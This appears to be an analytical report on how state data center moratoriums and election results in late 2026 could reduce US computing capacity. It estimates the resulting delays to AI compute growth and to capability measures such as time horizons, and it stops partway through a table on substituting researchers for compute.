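Oregon had already frozen data center projects on state land, and on October 9 it extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits until July 1, 2027. Unlike Hinojosa's moratorium, the Oregon freeze is already in force. In Ohio, both parties' nominees for governor supported a pause, so a supporter was likely to win whatever voters thought of the idea.

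Barkin and colleagues expect the US to add 62.2 GW of data center capacity in 2028. Texas accounts for close to 30% of that total. They estimate that about 30 GW would be in states where at least one candidate for governor wanted a pause. If the less restrictive candidate had won in every state, 5.7 GW would still have been exposed to a pause, mostly in Ohio and Oregon.

| States | Capacity expected in 2028 |
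|---|---|
| Texas | About 18 GW |
| States exposed whoever won, mainly Ohio and Oregon | 5.7 GW |
| Georgia and any other state where only one candidate wanted a pause | About 6 GW |
| All states where a candidate wanted a pause | About 30 GW |
| United States | 62.2 GW |

The Texas figure is calculated from the rounded percentage, and the 6 GW is what remains after subtracting Texas and the 5.7 GW from 30 GW. With Hinojosa's victory, at least 24 GW is in states where the next governor or current rules could stop new permits. Adding Georgia brings the total closer to 30 GW. However, these totals include projects that already have their permits.

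### Whether data centers decided the elections

In a Gallup poll in March, well before the November sell-off, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area. People often oppose construction near their homes but vote on other issues, so that poll alone would not have worried a governor very much.

The local ballots are better evidence. Voters favored restrictions or opposed development in 40 of the 41 local measures on November 3, according to a count Mesa cites from Ballotpedia, an election reference site. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Places that hold such votes tend to have an angry local campaign already, so they don't represent the country. But opponents of a project usually lose some of these contests, and a 40-to-1 record is hard to explain by selection alone.

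The issue's role in electing governors is less clear. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined two subjects, and someone can consider AI important without wanting less of it. Democrats also did well nearly everywhere, during an unpopular war and after a rise in interest rates, and would probably have won many of the same races even if data centers had not been an issue.

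Republican and Democratic nominees for governor took similar positions on data centers. Barkin and colleagues looked at the 20 major-party nominees in ten important data center states. Nine wanted a pause on new construction and eleven wanted conditions, and each position had about as much support in one party as in the other. In Texas, the governor had frozen permits, and his challenger accused him of not meaning it. The governor's defeat may show that voters doubted him on data centers, or that they were tired of him after nearly twelve years.

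Politicians will act on what they believe happened in the midterms, and that may matter more than the issue's true effect on the vote, which researchers will argue about for years. The trade publication DCD ran the results under the headline *Anti-data center candidates claim victory across the US in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). A governor who thinks the issue won her the job will be slow to abandon it, and Republicans who watched Abbott lose will hesitate to defend the industry.

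### What a Democratic Congress could do

*Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections* (Almazora, 2026), published on the day of the crash, noted that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a national moratorium on data centers. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would halt construction of new AI data centers until Congress passed safeguards for safety, jobs, electricity bills and the environment. It would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries without similar rules, which would make it harder for companies to build the same data centers abroad. A separate bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, targets AI development itself.

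More than 230 environmental and community groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on data center construction in December 2025. Elected Democrats have been less supportive. More than half the nominees for governor in the main data center states preferred setting conditions on construction to pausing it, even in a year when a pause was popular. Members of Congress from states that gain construction jobs have even less reason to vote for a national ban.

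Even a united party could not pass the bill, because it faces the same Senate filibuster as the superintelligence bill and President Trump would almost certainly veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Many Republicans would have to vote against their own president on one of his favorite projects.

From January, Democrats can do some things without Trump. Committee chairs can summon executives and demand documents about water use, power contracts and secret agreements with towns. State regulators can use what the hearings reveal, though the hearings themselves can't stop construction. Congress also writes the annual spending bills and could refuse to fund particular federal help for developers, such as staff to lease them government land. Trump could veto a spending bill over that, and the government could shut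 down if neither side gave way.

A Democratic majority can help the states most by blocking any bill that would override their moratoriums. Federal law overrides state law, so Congress could in principle end Hinojosa's moratorium and Hochul's, but that would take a new statute, and a majority in either chamber can keep one from coming to a vote. Republicans resisted overriding state AI rules even when they controlled both chambers. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered his advisers to draft a law overriding state AI rules, but he told them to leave state laws on data center infrastructure alone, apart from general permitting reform.

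Trump has tried to speed construction in the areas that federal agencies control. In July 2025 he ordered them to shorten environmental reviews for large data centers and to open federal land to developers, and the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for data centers. That September the Environmental Protection Agency started work on letting developers begin construction before they have an air permit, as long as they build only the parts of a site that emit nothing. In October the energy secretary asked federal regulators to take charge of connecting very large electricity users to interstate power lines.

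These measures can save months on some projects but would do little against a hostile governor. A private data center on federal land generally still needs a state air permit and a supply of electricity. Federal regulators have little authority over connections to the Texas grid, ERCOT, because it is largely separate from the rest of the country's. After the election Trump said he would work with states that want the projects, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026). That comes close to admitting he can't do much about states that don't.

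### How much of the 2028 build-out is exposed

The bank UBS estimates that about 30% of the capacity the US is expected to add in 2028 could be at risk. That share of the SemiAnalysis forecast would be almost 19 GW, close to the Texas total. The two firms may count different projects, so the match may be a coincidence, but any such estimate depends heavily on what happens in Texas.

Capacity at risk may not be lost. A project is at risk if it still needs a permit from a state that might stop issuing them. Whether it opens late depends on how long the pause lasts and how much spare time its schedule has. UBS itself did not expect construction to stop. The Chinese technology site TMTPost reported in August that the bank predicted worries about power prices, water and land would force the industry to change how it builds, while American investment in AI computing could reach about 3% of economic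 output by 2027.

The analytics firm Orennia estimates that 191 GW of planned capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, is newly at risk after the midterms (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is about three times what SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2028. The total must include plans for later years, and judging by Ohio's experience with its power requests, developers would probably never have built much of it.

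Local bans have delayed little construction so far. In September, SemiAnalysis found about 20 GW of projects in places with restrictions but expected only 1.5 GW to be delayed. Most of the rest either already had legal protection or would not need the blocked approval until the pause was over. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports 2.3 GW held up, compared with 38 GW due to open in 2027.

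If the September ratio held for the 30 GW in states with a pause candidate, only a little over 2 GW would be late. It probably won't hold, because developers had often avoided local bans by choosing sites outside them, and a statewide freeze on air permits covers every site in Texas. A long Texas freeze should delay well over 2 GW but well under 30 GW. Hinojosa's first directive will narrow that range more than further modeling could.

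The canceled projects are a reason to take local opposition seriously. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports that opposition accompanied at least $260 billion of cancellations in 2026. A gigawatt of AI data center costs roughly $50 billion with chips, or perhaps $15 billion without them, so the canceled projects could total anywhere from 5 GW to 17 GW. Opposition may not have caused all of these cancellations, since some projects may have failed for lack of power or money, and some developers will have taken the same plan to another town. But a count of bans would miss companies that gave up before the town voted, so the bans have probably had a larger effect than delaying three projects.

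Almost nobody expects much effect on projects due in 2027. Barkin and colleagues count 33.8 GW due that year in the top 20 states, about three quarters of it already under construction. Nomura, a Japanese bank, also considers 2028 projects much more exposed. A governor could in theory stop a half-built data center, though Hinojosa doesn't propose to. Doing so would put construction workers out of a job and invite a lawsuit from a company that had relied on its permits.

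Developers have three main ways around a freeze, and each has drawbacks. One is to generate their own power, which avoids the queue for the grid but requires an air permit from the same state. Abbott's September order showed how easily a governor can block grid connections and air permits at once. The SpaceX plant got its permit because Abbott lifted the order in time.

Developers can also move to a state that still wants data centers. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) reports that analysts expect the Democratic governors' victories to slow development across the country. Some of the affected projects will try to move. A large power connection is harder to replace than land, because a developer that gives up its place in the queue for power in Texas may have to join the back of another state's queue, behind other developers that moved. Moving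 makes most sense for projects that haven't secured power yet, which were unlikely to open in 2028 anyway.

Building abroad takes longer to arrange, and American export controls limit where the best chips can go. Developers could still serve customers from data centers abroad, since a user in Houston won't notice that an answer came from Canada. They will be more reluctant to train their most valuable models in countries whose security they trust less.

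A developer's cheapest option is to accept the governor's terms. Barkin and colleagues are less worried about states that impose conditions, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade, redesign the cooling or negotiate with the town, and then build. Amazon and Google have already begun to drop nondisclosure agreements. Hyperscalers can afford such conditions more easily than neoclouds, because a neocloud must persuade its lenders to cover the extra cost and its customer to wait.

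## How much less computing capacity there would be, and when

New computing capacity usually starts working one to three years after a company commits the money for it. The sell-off therefore came too late to change most of what will open in 2027, and its effect should first become visible in 2028. The faster compute grows, the less the sell-off matters, because an industry that doubles its output every nine months soon makes up for a lost month.

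### From a decision to a working chip

Getting power usually takes the longest. The utility has to study the request and may have to build a substation or new lines before it can supply a large site. Developers put up the building in the meantime and order chips late, so they don't pay for hardware they can't use yet.

The chips have their own chain of suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most advanced AI processors. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that can supply data as fast as the processor needs it. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory into one unit, and other companies assemble the units into servers.

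| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | 1–3 years, and as long as 7 in crowded areas |
| Construction of the building | 1–2 years, with large sites opening in phases |
| Making the processor | 3–4 months |
| Making the memory | About 6 months |
| Packaging, testing and server assembly | 2–4 months |
| Installation on site | A few weeks to several months |
| A new chip factory, if existing ones are full | 2–3 years |

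These figures are rough, and many of the stages overlap. A new site generally takes two to three years, while chips for a finished building can be running within a year of the order. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days, but it skipped the two slowest stages by moving into an empty factory and bringing in portable gas turbines.

### What companies have already bought

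Most of the American data centers due in 2027 are already under construction. Just before the election, Barkin and colleagues still expected the world to add more than 50 gigawatts (GW) of data center capacity that year. After the election, the consultancy Rystad Energy reported in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) that about half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 was under construction or already had a roof.

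Chip orders are also well advanced. Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion by late October, up from $279 billion three months earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The company expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in its 2028 fiscal year, roughly February 2027 to January 2028 (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026)), which implies sales of more than $700 billion. At its expected profit margins, making those products would cost a little over $200 billion, so the $390 billion covers nearly two years of production at that pace.

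Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 110% more than a year earlier. That quarter ended before the election, so it doesn't show what customers did afterwards. Nvidia's forecast is more useful because the company published it on November 17, after the election. Nvidia expects total revenue of $130 billion in the current quarter, 12% more than in the last one.

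However, the current quarter has an extra week, which makes demand look stronger in the headline figure than it is. Nvidia took in about $8.9 billion a week last quarter and forecasts about $9.3 billion a week for this one, so weekly revenue would grow only 4%, after 20% the quarter before. Growth could be higher, because Nvidia usually beats its forecasts by a few percent and this one assumes no sales of data center processors to China.

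Some of next year's growth may also come from higher prices. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. Regulators are also looking into Nvidia's accounting, so all of its figures should be treated with some caution. But Nvidia raised its forecast twelve days after the crash, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected customers to cancel.

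TSMC's plans show how slowly the earliest stage responds to changes in spending. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52–56 billion during the year, much of it on new factories. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts that this would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027. The spending was meant to increase supply in 2028 and 2029. The plan predates the sell-off, but a spending cut would be similarly slow to reduce supply.

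If a hyperscaler cut its budget in January 2027, it would probably still take most of the chips due in the first half of the year. It could leave some finished buildings partly empty from the autumn and drop sites due to open in 2028. If enough companies did the same, chipmakers would build fewer factories, with noticeable effects worldwide from about 2029.

### How fast compute is growing

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, 2026) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, after ChatGPT's release set off a rush for chips.

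Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind this estimate, works out the number of chips from companies' revenue, reported prices, analysts' estimates and press reports. It then converts the count for each type of chip into an equivalent number of H100s, Nvidia's most common model in 2023 and 2024. A chip that performs 2.3 times as many basic operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s.

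For most of the estimates, the top of the 90% range is about twice the bottom. The growth rate is probably more reliable, since estimates that are all 25% too high still give the right growth rate. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which had brought in no revenue by July but brought in $20 billion in the following quarter.

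Epoch AI's database counts chips when suppliers deliver them, and some then wait to be installed. If a lack of permits or power delayed construction, chips could pile up in warehouses while the database's figures kept rising.

Raw operations per second also understate how much more work the newest chips can do for AI agents, which read long documents and need a lot of fast memory. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* accounts for memory and the connections between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI expects the faster pace to slow, so the nine-month doubling time is safer to use.

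### What a loss costs in time

Growth this fast makes it possible to express lost compute as a delay. Suppose the industry would have added 100 units of compute in some period but adds only 70. If additions keep doubling every nine months, they will reach 100 a few months later. With *c* as the fraction lost and *T* as the doubling time, the delay *D* is:

D = T × log₂(1 / (1 − c))

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to return to the original level. Recovering from a 50% loss takes one doubling, or nine months, and recovering from a 30% loss takes 0.51 of a doubling, or 4.6 months.

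| Share of additions lost | Delay if additions double every 9 months | Delay if they double every 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months | 2.1 months |
| 20% | 2.9 months | 4.5 months |
| 30% | 4.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 14 months |

The result isn't very sensitive to errors in Epoch AI's estimate. If additions were growing 2.2-fold a year, a 30% loss would cause a delay of 5.4 months, and at 2.8-fold the delay would be 4.2 months.

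The formula assumes that additions stay 30% below the old path in every later year. If companies lose 30% in a single year and then return to their plans, the delay is shorter and shrinks over time. At 2.5-fold growth, the chips added in one year make up 60% of all chips in use at the end of that year. Losing 30% of them leaves total compute 18% short, a delay of 2.6 months. A year later, the missing chips are 7% of a larger total and the delay is down to one month, and after another year it is under two weeks. If the late sites open in the following year, the gap closes completely.

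### Why slower growth costs much more

A fall in the growth rate has the opposite effect, because each year's shortfall makes the next year's larger. If annual additions to computing capacity grow 2.5-fold a year, they are 6.25 times as large after two years. If they grow 1.8-fold a year, they are only 3.24 times as large by then and reach 6.25 times thirteen months late. The delay is nearly seven months for the level due after one year and twenty months for the level due after three.

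Whether growth will fall that far depends on how much companies spend on chips and how much computing they get for each dollar. Epoch AI's estimates, weighted by spending, imply that chips sold in late 2025 gave about 2.3 times as much computing per dollar as the H100, an improvement of roughly 40% a year since 2023. At that rate, spending on chips has to grow by almost 80% a year to keep compute growing 2.5-fold a year.

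Forecasters disagree about whether it will. The table applies each forecast for the coming year to two years in a row and assumes that computing per dollar keeps improving by 40%.

| Forecast | Growth in spending | Growth in compute | Delay after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue, fiscal 2028 | 75% | 2.5-fold | Under a month |
| TrendForce, nine cloud companies, 2027 | 47% | 2.1-fold | 6 months |
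| Ma, five hyperscalers, 2027 | 25% | 1.8-fold | 15 months |

The last row is fifteen months instead of thirteen because the unrounded growth rate is 1.75. The gap between Nvidia and the hyperscalers is puzzling because the hyperscalers are its largest customers. Part of the explanation is that other customers are growing faster. Nvidia's sales to smaller clouds, industry and other businesses rose 195% in a year, to $47.5 billion, and now make up 44% of its data center revenue. That group includes the neoclouds, so Nvidia's forecast relies partly on the buyers that have the most trouble borrowing. Chips may also take a larger share of the hyperscalers' budgets. Even so, at least one of the forecasts is probably wrong.

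This kind of slowdown could happen without a sell-off. If the five hyperscalers' spending rose by 80% a year from nearly $800 billion now, it would reach about $2.5 trillion in 2028, and very few people expect that. The sell-off's effect is only the difference between what companies would have spent without it and what they will now spend.

We can roughly estimate that difference from analysts' revisions. Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecasts by about 40% for neoclouds and by an average of 6% for Microsoft and Amazon. If neoclouds cut spending by about 40% and every hyperscaler cut it by 6%, total spending would be 9–10% lower and compute would arrive about six weeks late. Falling share prices probably explain only part of that reduction, because the analysts also considered permits and construction delays.

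### From American gigawatts to the world's compute

The other well-known estimate, from UBS, is that about 30% of the capacity the US expects to add in 2028 is at risk. Putting 30% into the formula gives 4.6 months, but that overstates the effect on the world's compute.

UBS counted only American sites. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the US. If that share holds, a 30% cut in American additions would reduce the world's additions by about 22%, a delay of about three months.

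The capacity at risk is also much larger than the capacity lost. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, uses a higher figure for capacity at risk than UBS does, but still doesn't think the boom is ending. Rystad Energy finds that only 16% of the capacity it expects still needs approval. Rystad expects about 3 GW to be late if Gina Hinojosa's pause in Texas lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027. That would be 5–8% of a year's American additions, depending on the forecast, and would delay the growth of global capacity by two to four weeks.

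| Case | Loss of the world's additions | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Texas pause until September 2027 | 3–6% | 2–4 weeks |
| Analysts' spending cuts, applied to the whole industry | 9–10% | 6 weeks |
| Everything UBS considers at risk, with a third rebuilt abroad | 14% | 2 months |
| Everything UBS considers at risk, with nothing replaced | 22% | 3 months |

These delays overlap, so the total delay is shorter than the sum of them. A site that can't get a permit no longer needs a loan, and a company that wanted to cut its budget may do so by dropping a delayed project in Texas.

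Gigawatts are also a poor measure of compute. A data center uses about twice as much power as the chips inside it, mostly because of cooling and other equipment, so a 1 GW site can power around 700,000 H100s. It could power fewer of the newer chips, since each draws more, but together they would provide considerably more compute. Compute per chip can also change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65% in one quarter, while the computing power shipped doubled.

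According to an older Epoch AI estimate, leading chips deliver about 40% more computing per watt each year. At that rate, a site that opens a year late would have about 40% more compute than first planned, provided its owner can buy the latest chips. Companies can also replace old chips in existing buildings. Refitting a 1 GW site with chips that are twice as efficient doubles its compute without any new permit or power line.

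A refit on that scale might cost $35 billion, so it is an option for a rich company that can't get permission to build, but not for a neocloud that can't borrow. This is one reason to expect state moratoriums to reduce computing capacity by less than their share of planned gigawatts suggests.

### When less money would change little

All these calculations assume that cutting a dollar of spending removes a dollar's worth of compute. That is true only if money is what limits the industry. If companies already want more chips than suppliers can make, some of them can drop out without reducing the number sold.

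When chips are in short supply, a fall in demand reduces sales only if demand drops below what factories can make. If factories can make 10 million chips and customers want 13 million, a 20% fall cuts demand to 10.4 million, and the factories still sell everything they make. A 40% fall cuts demand to 7.8 million, and the world gets 22% fewer chips.

There is good evidence that such a shortage existed this autumn. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March that packaging and memory limited the output of AI chips in 2025. In October, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) still treated memory as the limit when it estimated how many chips the industry could make through 2027. The analysts Subhani spoke to in early November also thought demand exceeded supply.

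The size and duration of the shortage are much less certain. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that global capacity to run a given model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the amount of text that models process was growing about tenfold. If both continued, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple every year, and no plausible fall in share prices could offset that. But the demand figure comes from rough indicators, such as Google's published totals, and some of that text comes from small, cheap models. OpenAI's flat revenue this autumn is also hard to reconcile with tenfold growth in what customers are willing to pay for.

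Power may be the tighter limit in some places. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, reported in August that power and other constraints were delaying more projects than moratoriums were. In late 2025, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. A company in that position can postpone some chip orders without losing any working compute.

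Lower chip prices could also offset part of a spending cut. Nvidia keeps about $75 of every $100 in sales after paying for the product. If customers' chip budgets fell by 20%, it could sell them the same chips for 20% less and still make a large profit. It would much prefer to sell fewer chips at full price, but it has promised its suppliers $390 billion and can't easily stop the chips from arriving. A modest spending cut in 2027 might therefore reduce Nvidia's profits more than it reduces compute. Builders and utilities, which supply the rest of a data center, have much thinner margins and couldn't lower their prices as much.

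Memory makers could turn a temporary loss of computing capacity into a lasting one. They have to decide now on the factories that will supply chips in 2029, and they have made deep cuts before. When memory prices collapsed in late 2022, SK hynix said it would reduce its investment for the following year by more than half. Decisions about factories depend more on memory prices than on share prices, and AI demand has kept memory scarce. But SK hynix and Samsung had lost more than half their market value by early November. If they became cautious at the same time as their customers, capacity would grow more slowly for several years, which is the kind of loss that delays AI development most.

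## What less computing capacity would do to AI progress

How long a chip shortage delays better models depends on what developers cut, how fast their methods improve, and whether finding better methods also requires chips.

### How developers divide their compute

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, takes a small part of the company's spending on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, and that final runs accounted for 9.6% of it. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs accounted for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Experiments leave chips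 idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computation than of the spending.

Serving users takes up to half of a developer's compute. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and users, after giving research more in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic seems to be moving the other way. According to Epoch AI, users accounted for 40% of its 2025 compute spending, or $2.7 billion, compared with $4.1 billion for research. In the first half of 2026, users accounted for less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

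If final runs still took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, they used about 5% of its total compute. OpenAI could then have lost a tenth of its chips and still trained its next model at the planned size, by running fewer experiments or serving fewer users. The setback would have come with the following model, for which it would have tested fewer ideas. However, a final run needs a very large number of closely connected chips, so a delay at one big data center could hold up a model even if the company had enough chips elsewhere.

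### From compute to capability

A developer can make a model more capable by training it with more compute or by finding a better method. Researchers combine the two as effective compute, the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the method. A developer that doubles its training compute and finds a method that needs half as much compute for the same result has four times the effective compute.

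*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much this increases capability. The paper measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model with a time horizon of one day succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a day. The paper estimates that each doubling of effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37%, so a hundredfold gain lengthens it about eightfold, for example from one day to eight.

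Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by running it for longer on each question, which uses more of the compute reserved for users. If a shortage led them to cut that time, people might get weaker answers from the same model.

Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, twice as fast as the world's supply of AI chips has grown, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Leading developers achieved this partly by taking a growing share of the supply, which they can't do for much longer. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used a little under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they used 40% then, and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it by the end of 2027. After that, their compute could grow only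 as fast as the total.

### How long a hundredfold gain would take

If, for illustration, a developer's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and its methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, and a hundredfold gain takes about 2.3 years. If hardware growth falls to 1.8-fold, roughly what the slowest spending forecast for the hyperscalers implies, effective compute grows 5.4-fold a year and the same gain takes about 2.7 years. The delay is only about five months because the methods still improve threefold a year.

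Slower hardware growth might also slow improvements in methods. If hardware grew 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, it would double 36% less often. If the efficiency of methods also doubled 36% less often, it would grow about twofold a year. The hundredfold combined gain from hardware and methods would then take 3.6 years, fifteen months longer than at the faster rates.

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of published estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The estimates differ partly because some track the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, while others track the cost of running a model that reaches it.

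The best current estimate of how fast AI models are becoming more compute-efficient is probably about 2.5-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches this figure by pooling four estimates, and gives a range of roughly 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Tadepalli relies most on an estimate of how much less compute models need each year to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. That estimate is based on the prices of a small number of open models over a short period, and it is an imperfect guide to training costs because it measures the cost of running models. The other three estimates concern training.

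| Yearly improvement in methods | Time for a hundredfold gain | Delay if only hardware slows | Delay if methods slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (low) | 3.5 years | 14 months | 23 months |
| 2.5-fold (central) | 2.5 years | 7 months | 17 months |
| 3-fold (older estimate) | 2.3 years | 5 months | 15 months |
| 7.5-fold (high) | 1.6 years | 2 months | 11 months |

Under the central estimate, the delay is seven months if finding better methods doesn't depend on chips and seventeen months if it depends on them completely. Most of the sell-off's possible effect on AI progress therefore depends on how much researchers need chips to find better methods.

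Hardware may also matter more at the frontier than the central estimate suggests. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that training compute for the leading models grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it covered, while methods shared across the industry became only 7.5 times as efficient. On those figures, training compute accounts for about four fifths of the doublings in effective compute. Shared methods helped more with smaller models, and some developers had private methods that made a large difference.

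All the delays in the table assume that hardware growth falls and stays lower. A temporary setback would cause a much shorter delay. The spending cuts analysts have forecast since the sell-off would make compute arrive about six weeks late. If methods improved on schedule, effective compute would be about three weeks late, because hardware accounts for half of effective compute growth in the central case. If methods also fell six weeks behind, effective compute would be six weeks late. Outsiders could not detect either delay from a company's release dates.

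### Why better methods may need more chips

Researchers usually test a new idea on a small model, because a full-size test would take as much computing as a real training run. The small test can mislead them, since some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, and others show little benefit until the model is large.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the second problem is serious. Earlier work had estimated that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers retrained small models without the main improvements of those years, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the remaining gain they could explain came from switching from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with compute. The paper argues that limits on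 compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially if most other large gains also grow with compute.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* had reached the opposite conclusion, that gains that depend on scale are negligible, by fitting equations to published results. The newer work is more convincing because it is based on experiments, but its conclusion depends heavily on one switch that happened years ago, and recent improvements may not follow the same pattern.

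*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a reason to expect less of a slowdown. Barnett listed 36 innovations behind two leading models of the time, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute developing each one took. About half would have been possible even if nobody could use more than eight H100 chips. He concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

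Counting innovations gives a small trick the same weight as the transformer, so half of the innovations might account for much less than half of the progress. But the transformer's history partly supports Barnett. Its inventors trained it in 2017 on one machine with eight chips, but other people then needed far more compute to find out how good it was. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the related point that a better training method may not help until developers have enough compute to use it. Slow hardware growth could therefore delay the benefits of methods that researchers already know.

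Barnett also found that innovations requiring substantial compute needed twice as much each year as the year before. A developer whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year can therefore run 25% more of these projects every year. If its compute grows only 1.8-fold, it can run 10% fewer each year. Slower growth would not affect the half of the listed innovations that need little compute.

### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

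Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute for experiments. Their model has two equations, where *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute, *A* is the efficiency of methods and *E* is compute for experiments:

Y = k × (A × C)^0.45

growth of A = r × growth of E

In these equations *k* and *r* are constants, and growth means doublings per year. If *C* and *E* both grow half as fast, *A* and the time horizon also grow half as fast. *A* would at first grow somewhat faster than this, but Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the difference would fade within months.

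The first equation was checked on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family vary in size but were trained with nearly the same methods, so differences within a family should come mainly from compute. On a chart with logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line, and one slope fitted both families well. The line flattened a little among the largest models.

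The paper then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, which showed compute growth slowing from about 2028. AI systems would complete one-month tasks half the time by 2029 on the old trend, but not until 2033 with the slowdown. At an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years. If the flattening among the largest models is real, delays would be longer, and even a 50% success rate on one-week tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

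These dates are already outdated. The study used a time horizon that doubled about every seven months, but Tadepalli reports that in METR's newer figures it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If that continues, AI systems could reach some of these milestones before the slowdown begins. The sell-off also came too late to have much effect on what AI systems achieve in 2027.

The model can still roughly estimate what happens afterwards. If hardware growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold a year, the time horizon would double about every 204 days instead of every 131. A tenfold increase would take 22 months instead of 14.

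The model probably exaggerates the effect. Compute and time horizons both rose steadily from 2019 to 2025, but so did the number of researchers, so the trends alone can't separate the effect of compute from that of staff. Whitfill and colleagues added staff to the model, using an earlier estimate for OpenAI in which labor contributed about two thirds of the input to algorithmic progress and experimental compute one third. Halving compute growth then cut time-horizon growth by about 45%, only slightly less than the original 50%, because training compute still matters directly. With the same estimate, the seven-to-seventeen-month range in the table above narrows to about nine months, but this assumes that companies keep hiring at the same rate, which a company short of money may not do.

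### Whether researchers can replace compute

A developer with fewer chips could hire more researchers to plan each experiment carefully. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace one input with another when relative prices change. If compute becomes twice as expensive relative to researchers' pay, companies use half as much compute per researcher when the elasticity is 1 and a quarter as much when it is 2. When the elasticity is 0, they don't change the mix, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

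Economists call two inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. A standard formula for research effort *F*, with compute *K*, labor *L* and elasticity *σ*, is:

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The ½s weight the two inputs equally, which is an arbitrary choice. An elasticity of exactly 1 requires a slightly different formula. The table shows what happens if research labor suddenly increases a thousandfold, as it might if AI systems could do researchers' jobs.

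| Elasticity | Research effort with 1,000 times the labor | Loss from halving compute, before the increase | Loss from halving compute, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
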